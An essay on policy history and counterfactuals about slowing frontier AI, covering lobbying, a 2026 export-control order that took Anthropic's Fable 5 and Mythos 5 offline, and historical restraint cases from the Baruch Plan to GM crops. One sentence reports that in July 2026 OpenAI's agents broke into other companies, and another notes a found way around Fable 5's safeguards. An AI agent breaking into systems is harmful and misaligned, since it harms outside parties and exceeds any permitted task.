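The companies cared a great deal about AI policy. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted more than 450 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda". Transformer reports that Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project"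 and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Money also came from people who feared AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded CSET, RAND and a program that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Several of the officials who designed the 2022 chip controls had worked in this circle. Their influence shows that people worried about advanced AI could change federal policy. But they used it mainly to slow China, which was much easier to ask of Washington than limiting American companies.

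In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. Lobbying therefore cannot fully explain why Congress passed no limits on training. Legislators were willing to defend the right to regulate AI but had not agreed on how to use it.

### The Commerce Department order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed what it could do under existing law. On June 2, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the order disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Soon afterward an American company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it, according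 to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could have access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the requirement covered its own foreign employees, and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that both models were offline within hours.

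The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rule. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 export law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. That rule applies to a specific list of countries, including China and Russia, but the department used it to justify a ban on foreigners from all countries.

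The weaker part of the legal case was the claim that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside the export rules, and a bill before Congress would have extended the rules to cover it. The best argument on the other side is that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that program inside the United States as an export.

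Anthropic protested but complied. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to challenge the controls. Three days later the department let selected American organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. According to a letter that DW describes, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them, and cooperate with the government. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that customers began to regain access to Fable on July 1.

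The order restricted access to the models but did not restrict training. Anthropic's American employees could keep using both models and start on the next one. Any effect on development came through foreign researchers, who lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks at a company whose models were writing 80% of its code, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting ban of this kind would make it very hard for American companies to keep the foreign talent they depend on. An administration that wanted to slow frontier research could have used the same rule to do so.

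The government's motives were also mixed. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, criticized the government for applying export controls selectively to a company it disliked. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerability (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the vulnerability was minor and that other public models had the same abilities. At the same time, Goldstein notes, Anthropic reportedly had engineers working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations. The government wanted both to control these models and to use them, which gave it little reason to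 stop anyone from building better ones.

Other companies noticed. On June 26 another developer released its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary the review process is after what happened to Anthropic. One letter had made informal requests much more persuasive, and no such letter existed in 2023.

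### The European Union, Britain and China

European regulators had already shown that they could quickly remove a model from a market. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had changed its privacy notices and added an age check. OpenAI continued to work on new models while the service was blocked.

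The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, goes further than anything in American federal law. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But these duties began only in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them a year after that. France, Germany and Italy had tried to weaken the rules in late 2023, partly to protect companies such as Mistral. The Union could have made a dangerous model less profitable by closing a large market to it, but could not have stopped an American company from training one.

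Britain had no law on frontier models. In 2023 its government chose to rely on existing regulators and voluntary testing, and in 2024 it promised legislation that it then postponed. A British limit on training would have affected one major laboratory, DeepMind, whose American owner could have moved the work.

China's government had the most power over its own companies and showed it in 2020, when it halted Ant Group's stock market launch two days before trading was due to begin. In August 2023 it began requiring security reviews for chatbots offered to the public. The rules were mainly about political content, and they exempted research and models that the public could not use. Officials had softened an earlier draft that would have required everything a chatbot wrote to be true. They also wanted Chinese companies to catch up, so a slowdown in China in 2023 would have depended more on the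 government changing its aims than on a new law.

### Lack of power or lack of will

Some of this record supports the view that the American government lacked the power to slow frontier AI. No existing statute clearly allowed a president to prohibit an American company from training a model in the United States with American staff. The government used the Defense Production Act to obtain reports and the export rules to control access, and both uses were legally contestable. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must act if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

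But Congress could have granted the missing authority at any time. It already requires federal approval for new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear plants, and in 2023 the head of the leading AI company proposed to Congress that AI be licensed. Congress lacked a majority that wanted to use that power on AI. In July 2026, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argued in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate it at home without stifling competition. If they are right, fear of China was a poor reason for inaction, though many legislators accepted it.

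The order of June 2026 also suggests that governments did not simply lack the power to act. An administration that opposed regulation found a usable law within days because someone had shown it a specific threat. The same law was available when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Biden's officials could have sent OpenAI a similar letter, and OpenAI might well have complied as fast as Anthropic did. But the officials had seen no comparable demonstration of danger and, as far as anyone has disclosed, never considered sending one.

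Lack of will therefore better explains why the government did not interrupt access to a model for a few weeks than lack of authority does. A pause of a year or more, however, would have had to survive lawsuits and the November 2024 election, and only a statute could have given it much chance. In that case the two explanations are hard to separate, because the president's lack of authority came from Congress's lack of will.

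A determined president might have built the necessary majority, given how many people told pollsters they wanted AI to slow down. Nobody tried, so the polls remain the main evidence that it was possible. Sullivan's view that Congress "only tends to react when there are real world impacts" is evidence against it. A partial test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Two months later, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that public demand for action was growing and that politics was "shifting fast", but that Trump still opposed regulation. If break-ins did not produce a law within two months, an open letter about future dangers was unlikely to produce one in 2023.

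## What earlier attempts to restrain technologies show

After August 1945, every government knew that the atomic bomb was dangerous, and until 1949 only the United States could build one. This monopoly is the closest historical parallel to the years when nearly all frontier AI developers were under American jurisdiction. The American government proposed a restriction during the monopoly, but none was adopted.

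### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Some scientists wanted to negotiate before the atomic bomb existed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling it. Roosevelt ignored the advice and came to suspect that Bohr was a security risk. That September, two American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

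The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and its consultants, who included David Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group did not think inspectors alone could stop countries from making bombs in secret. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run every plant capable of producing bomb material, and spread these plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own.

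*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assumed that the American atomic monopoly would end anyway, and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The proposed international authority would first take control of raw materials. The report left most of the later steps to negotiation, including when the United States would give up its bombs. It reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, the country would still have its plants and be in a favorable position, a conclusion Soviet readers could also draw.

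President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. In his speech of June 14, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable.

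Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then consider how to enforce the ban. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the American offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its uranium supplies and its scientific progress, before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

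Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union changed its position on the Baruch Plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept inspections even if the United States stopped producing bombs. On December 31, 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

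The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years after the first American test, as Bush and Conant had warned. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, American intelligence analysts had considered mid-1953 the most probable date and repeated that estimate three weeks after the explosion. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American project, had thought Soviet industry too backward to build a bomb so soon. Spying had shortened the Soviet program by a year or two.

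*you need to know about the baruch plan*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong, says that the Soviet atomic test ended the chance to create a central atomic authority. But the Baruch Plan had already failed by early 1947, more than two years before that test. Arms control succeeded later, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals. In 1963 they agreed to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their long-range missiles. This is direct evidence against the idea that restriction becomes impossible once a second power has caught up. However, those treaties limited weapons that both sides already had, and came too late to prevent an arms race.

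### Whether a better offer would have worked

A fairer order of steps might have helped, but probably not enough. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. Stalin distrusted foreign inspectors and had little fear of an arms race. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe after sending most of their soldiers home. They also expected to keep their lead for years, so they saw little reason to trade it away.

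Files from Stalin's archive make the Soviet position look slightly more flexible than it seemed at the time. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a November 1946 cable in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet plan. Stalin approved it two days later. But in August 1945 he had started a crash program to build the bomb, and he wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly. Endorsing inspection in general terms served that purpose without committing him to admit inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own.

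Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required a very different history. Stalin might have died in the fall of 1945, for instance, or the two countries might have had equal forces and found a symmetrical bargain easier. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. Their judgment seems right for 1946 but less certain for 1944, when Bohr wanted to begin talks. The Soviet effort was still small then, as the historian Holloway notes. It became a crash program only after the Americans had shown that a bomb worked.

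The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years. It gave the United States something to bargain with, but no authority over Soviet laboratories and less influence than many officials had hoped. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes a series of crises that began in 1947, while only the United States had the bomb, and peaked with the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in June 1948. Some generals and journalists wanted to preserve the monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. But the public was tired of fighting, and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

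The next lead was shorter. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon with thermonuclear fuel nine months later, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviet Union did not have a design comparable to the American one until November 1955.

The most important difference for the single-jurisdiction claim is that an American halt in 1946 would not have stopped the Soviet program, which already had the basic science and a good deal of stolen information. An American halt in AI in 2023 might have slowed Chinese developers, who were still learning from each new American model, so a domestic halt is more promising for AI than it was for the bomb. AI is harder to restrain in other respects. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and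 sell it throughout the economy. They also note that additional nuclear weapons lose much of their value once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own work without a treaty. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

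In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

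The moratorium lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have broken it. The field was small, and most of the people in it knew one another and depended on public grants. No company had yet invested much in the technique. Researchers also had a reason to cooperate, because they feared that legislators would write stricter rules if they did not write their own.

Commercial competition soon tested the rules that followed. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to produce human insulin flew to a military laboratory in England because it could not get a suitable high-security laboratory at home. Contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, which one of the letter's signers had helped found in 1976, built the human gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human tissue. The NIH rules did not cover that method, and Genentech's team produced human insulin first. By the early 1980s, after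 years without an accident, NIH had relaxed most of the restrictions.

The rules also had little effect on a government determined to ignore them. During the 1970s the Soviet Union built a secret biological weapons program that used the new genetic methods, although it had signed a treaty banning such weapons. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

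### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power shows that a country can restrain a valuable technology for decades. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply more than half of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. Utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors, and nobody in the country began building a new one between 1978 and 2013.

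The United States never banned nuclear power plants. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, began work in 1975 and kept adding safety requirements, some of which forced builders to redo finished work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it added many more. Local opponents delayed plants in court while interest on the construction loans accumulated. But orders had begun to collapse before the accident, because interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline regulation caused.

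Other countries kept building reactors. France began a large building program in 1974 and eventually got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, and China has built dozens of reactors since. The American slowdown may still have held back reactor design abroad, since most new plants use improved versions of types developed before 1970. This is weak evidence, because those types work well and utilities have good reasons to prefer a familiar design.

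Americans could give up new reactors without any household losing electricity, because coal plants could supply it instead. The choice did serious harm, since coal smoke has killed many more people than reactor accidents have, but it gave no rival country a decisive advantage.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

When Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many people expected a cloned baby within a few years. President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning within about two weeks, and dozens of countries later outlawed the practice. The United States never passed a federal law against it, but nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

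Law is only part of the explanation. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and few parents would accept that failure rate for a child. People who want children can usually turn to other fertility treatments. Grace thinks cloning and genetic modification would make a country more competitive, but that advantage would take a generation to appear, and most governments plan over much shorter periods.

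Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. The CRISPR method, introduced in 2012, made such changes much cheaper and easier. In December 2015 the organizers of an international meeting in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create edited children before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. In a spending bill that month, Congress also barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of the technique, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban.

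The restraint failed in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans but not made them public. China's guidelines already prohibited the experiment but specified no serious penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practicing medicine illegally. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a crime.

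The restraint on heritable human gene editing survived He Jiankui's breach of it. Most scientists condemned him, and there was no rush to copy him. The harm also stayed limited because other clinics could not duplicate the gene-edited twins. A developer that broke an AI pause and published the resulting model would damage the pause much more, because anyone could copy the file.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

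European governments restrained genetically modified crops even though most scientific bodies found the approved ones no more dangerous than ordinary crops. The European Union stopped approving new varieties in 1998, after several member states refused to cooperate, and did not approve another until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and won. European farmers still grew very little modified food, and for most of the period since 1998 their only modified crop has been an insect-resistant corn, planted mainly in Spain. A 2015 law let each country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half did.

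Europe could restrict the growing of genetically modified crops because it had plenty of ordinary ones and could import what it did not grow. Its livestock eat large amounts of modified soybeans from North and South America, so the restriction partly moved production abroad. Some research moved too. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

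But European rules also slowed work in other countries. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a modified wheat that was nearly ready to sell, largely because American and Canadian farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Farmers first grew modified wheat commercially in the 2020s, in Argentina. Buyers had this much influence because modified grain can mix with ordinary grain and put a country's whole export crop at risk. If Europe bars an AI model, the developer's other sales are not put at risk in this way.

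A rule in one country can hold back a whole field if that country has most of the important developers or customers. Grace reports, for example, that from the 1970s to the 2000s the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The United States also had most of the leading AI developers in 2020 and 2023.

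### How AI compares

The ratings in this table are rough judgments. The AI ratings apply to frontier training, because the use of finished models is much harder to monitor.

| Case | Actors able to go ahead | Commercial value at the time | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | One government, then two | Low, but great military value | Low before a test | None | High |
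| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small group of laboratories | Unproven | Low, except to colleagues | Older methods, for some research | Moderate |
| American nuclear power after the 1970s | Many utilities under one regulator | High | Very high | Coal and gas | Divided |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low | Low until someone announces a birth | Other fertility treatments | High |
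| Modified crops in Europe | A few seed companies and many farmers | Moderate | High, since tests can identify the crop | Ordinary crops | Low among scientists, higher among the public |
| AI in 2020 | Very few companies | Mostly unproven | Medium | Smaller models and ordinary software | Low |
| AI in 2023 | Several American companies, with Chinese ones behind | High and rising | Medium | Existing models, for many uses | Divided |

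These cases support Grace's view that slowing a technology out of caution is "commonplace". They also show that restraint does not require a world government or perfect compliance, and that rules can last for decades even when they make a country somewhat poorer.

Skeptics reply that nobody has restrained a technology as valuable as AI or as easy to copy. Nuclear power weakens the point about value, because cheap, plentiful electricity was worth a great deal. But a country that gave up nuclear power did not fall behind in every other industry, which is what many officials fear would happen with AI. The point about copying is stronger, because a trained model can be copied much faster than a reactor can be built or a modified seed grown. But it is mainly a reason to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, as Barnett recommends.

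Whether countries restrained a technology seems to have depended less on agreement about its danger than on how much they would lose by going without it. The United States and the Soviet Union both built the atomic bomb even though nearly everyone feared it. Europe kept genetically modified crops out of its fields for decades, although most scientists considered them safe. Europeans could grow other crops, and Americans could build power plants that weren't nuclear, but Stalin saw no substitute for an atomic bomb while the United States had one.

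By that standard, 2020 was a favorable time to restrain AI. Few companies could build the largest models, hardly anyone's business depended on them, and ordinary software did most of the same jobs. AI then resembled biology in 1974, except that almost nobody doing the work was asking to stop. Berg had postponed one of his own experiments before he asked others to wait, but in 2020 the people most able to build larger language models were racing to do so.

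A public appeal in 2023 closely resembled Berg's, but most of its signers did not run the leading AI laboratories. The companies that ran those laboratories had raised billions of dollars from investors, whereas the biologists of 1974 had relied on government grants that came with conditions. Ordinary customers could have made do with existing models during a pause, but the many officials in Washington who already saw AI as a race with China would have found them a poor substitute for newer ones.

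Temporary halts have also ended in different ways. The biologists resumed after seven months because the Asilomar meeting gave them rules to work under. Germany suspended operations at its older reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to close all its reactors, as a powerful movement had wanted for decades, and shut the last ones in 2023. The six-month AI pause proposed in the 2023 letter had no agreed safety rules to replace it and no established movement to prolong it, so neither case is a reliable guide to what would have happened when it ended.

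## What restrictions in 2020, 2023 and 2024 would have looked like

An American restriction would have delayed AI development only until someone elsewhere caught up. Two simple formulas illustrate how long that might have taken, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured most of their inputs.

One measure is the catch-up time *L*/*s*, where *L* is the leader's lead and *s* is the follower's speed as a fraction of its usual pace. It suits a follower that lacks know-how. An 18-month lead lasts 18 months if the follower keeps its usual pace (*s* = 1) and 36 months if it slows to half that pace (*s* = 0.5). If the leader lifts its restriction once the follower has caught up, and continues at its old speed, *L*/*s* is also the delay to the whole field.

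The other extends the earlier example of a follower with only a tenth of the compute it needs, by letting the follower add chips. If better methods cut the need by a factor of *g* each year and the follower's compute grows by a factor of *h*, the shortage shrinks by a factor of (*gh*)^t in *t* years and disappears when

t = ln 10 / ln(gh)

| Yearly gain from methods (*g*) | Yearly growth in compute (*h*) | Time to catch up |
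|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40 months |
| 3 | 1 | 25 months |
| 3 | 2 | 15 months |
| 60 | 1 | Under 7 months |
| 60 | 2 | Under 6 months |

Extra chips matter much less if methods improve at the high end of the estimates Barnett cites. Doubling the follower's compute every year then saves it only about a month. Export controls would therefore have protected an American halt well only if methods improved slowly.

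### A limit at the scale of GPT-3 in 2020

Suppose that in the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI described GPT-3, the federal government had forbidden anyone to train a larger model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations.

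Very few developers worked at that scale. According to Epoch AI, the first two models above 10^23 operations were game-playing programs that DeepMind published in 2017, and the next was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts five such models by 2020 and 32 by 2022. The limit would have bound OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and perhaps Nvidia, which built a very large model with Microsoft in 2021. It would probably have stopped DeepMind's Gopher first. DeepMind trained Gopher in London in late 2020 and announced it a year later, so the US government would have needed Google or the British government to cooperate.

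Enforcement would have been easy by later standards. A training run the size of GPT-3's used about 3,000 of the best Nvidia chips of the time for a month, and only a few companies had that many in one place. Officials could have asked each company what it was training. No law clearly let them forbid a run, but a company with little revenue from language models would have had less reason to sue than it would today.

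Foreign developers reached GPT-3's scale in a little over a year. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced a slightly larger model in August 2021. That fall the Chinese company Inspur announced Yuan 1.0, which has 245 billion parameters and took about as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI had published no larger language model in the meantime, so both companies had a detailed description of GPT-3 and little newer to copy, which is nearly the position an American halt would have left them in. On this evidence, a Chinese company could have passed the American limit after about 16 months. Chips would not have held it back, since Inspur needed only about 2,000 and American export controls did not yet exist.

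If Washington had lifted the limit at that point and American companies had resumed at their old pace, everything after GPT-3 would have arrived 16 months later. ChatGPT would have appeared around March 2024 and GPT-4 that July. The delay could have been longer. Hao's Chinese source suggested that a Chinese company able to surpass GPT-3 might not have found the money to try.

But the delay could also have been shorter, because a popular chatbot did not need a model larger than GPT-3. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from the original GPT-3. A developer could have turned GPT-3 into something like ChatGPT without breaking the rule. The public excitement and investment might then have come when they did, and companies would have pressed the government to lift the limit.

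If the government had kept the limit anyway, and other countries had adopted it, better methods would gradually have weakened it. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI finished training it in August 2022. The second formula, with 67 in place of 10 and no growth in compute, gives a wait of 3.8 years at *g* = 3, so a developer restricted to GPT-3's scale could have matched GPT-4 in the middle of 2026. At *g* = 16 the wait is a year and a half. The longer figure seems more likely under a limit, since many of the best methods help mainly in large runs.

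The side effects would have been mild at first. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and was the most celebrated scientific use of AI in 2020, used a small fraction of GPT-3's compute. Most businesses used no language model at all. The main harm would have come later, from delays to useful products. Safety researchers would also have spent the extra time without a model like GPT-4, so Amodei's complaint about early pauses applies even more strongly here.

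The hardest part to imagine is the motive for imposing the limit. In November 2020 the White House told federal agencies to avoid rules that needlessly hampered AI innovation. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the best-known warning about the size of language models, appeared in March 2021 and mostly concerned bias, environmental harm and misleading text. Those were reasons for caution but would hardly have persuaded a president to stop a whole line of research.

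### The open letter of March 2023

The 2023 case requires less speculation because someone actually proposed a restriction that year. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, and its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

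Other AI research could continue during the pause, while developers and outside experts wrote shared safety rules for advanced systems. Independent auditors would then enforce those rules. The letter also called for government measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It quoted OpenAI's recent statement that limiting the growth of compute might be important at some point, and said that point had come.

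Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 initial signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The institute's staff had written the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both leading AI researchers. Someone posted it online before the institute was ready, and pranksters added false names, so the institute had to change how it checked signatures. The total eventually reached 31,810.

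The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the March letter. Musk did, although he had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. On May 30, Sam Altman signed a different, one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for any work to stop. Fortune (2023) noted that many of the statement's other signers had not signed the March letter either.

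Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four researchers cited in the letter had expressed concern about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the organizers of "virtue signaling", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. Even people who wanted to slow AI disliked the details. Astral Codex Ten reported that when the Center for Effective Altruism held a debate on pausing that fall, the organizers could not find anyone to argue for a plain six-month pause.

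The most damaging criticism came from Altman, who told an audience at MIT in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier draft of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that it was not and would not be "for some time". In the same talk, he predicted the end of the era of "giant, giant models", according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023).

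### What six months would have stopped

A six-month pause that began when the letter appeared would have ended in late September 2023. Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, which meant until the middle of November. OpenAI could therefore have agreed to the pause without canceling anything it had announced. Marcus pointed out in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that GPT-5 was almost the only thing the letter would have paused and that it seemed to be on pause anyway. He guessed that early tests had disappointed the company. OpenAI did not release a model much larger than GPT-4 until February 2025.

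The blog Planned Obsolescence argued at the time that most laboratories could not train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so the request might affect only OpenAI. It raised the concern that the others would use the pause to build models as large as GPT-4, and that OpenAI would feel pressure to jump further ahead when the pause ended.

Google was probably the exception. In May 2023 it announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in June The Decoder (2023) reported that the newly merged Google DeepMind was developing it. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as GPT-4. Google has not published the dates of the run, but a pause that spring or summer would very likely have interrupted it. Users would have received Gemini Ultra in the summer of 2024 instead of February. It was only slightly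 better than GPT-4 on most tests, so the best models available in the meantime would have been about as capable without it.

A pause also does little to slow developers who are still preparing. thezvi expected OpenAI to keep collecting data and improving its methods, use its chips for GPT-4 in the meantime, and then release GPT-5 six months late with almost six months' worth of improvements. The field as a whole would have been delayed by at most six months, and probably by close to nothing.

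Foreign competition was not an obstacle to a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says six months is too short for other countries to catch up, and later evidence supports this. Epoch AI's measurements suggest that the American lead in those years was between seven and 14 months. If so, a competitor working at full speed could not have closed it in six.

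Enforcement was left vague, though the institute suggested a limit on training compute. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed two models from 2024 that were at least as good as GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each took about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, less than GPT-4 did. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 took up to 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4, so their developers could have obeyed the limit by making them somewhat smaller. A ban on anything "more powerful" than GPT-4 would have covered all five, but nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be before training it.

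If governments had extended the pause to 18 months, with a rule strict enough to stop these models, American developers would have been paused until September 2024. Epoch AI's list includes a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, that was released in August 2024 and took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Chinese developers would therefore have caught up at about the time the pause ended, if they had kept their usual pace. They would probably have needed longer, because they would have had fewer American models to learn from. Eighteen months is close to the longest American pause that the evidence supports without assuming that *s* is low.

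The letter mostly influenced public and political discussion of AI. Tegmark told Albergotti in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause. He wanted people to feel safe discussing one, because many had been afraid of looking like Luddites. Senate hearings and a British summit followed within eight months. ChatGPT's popularity would have produced some of that attention anyway, but the letter gave legislators a specific proposal to react to.

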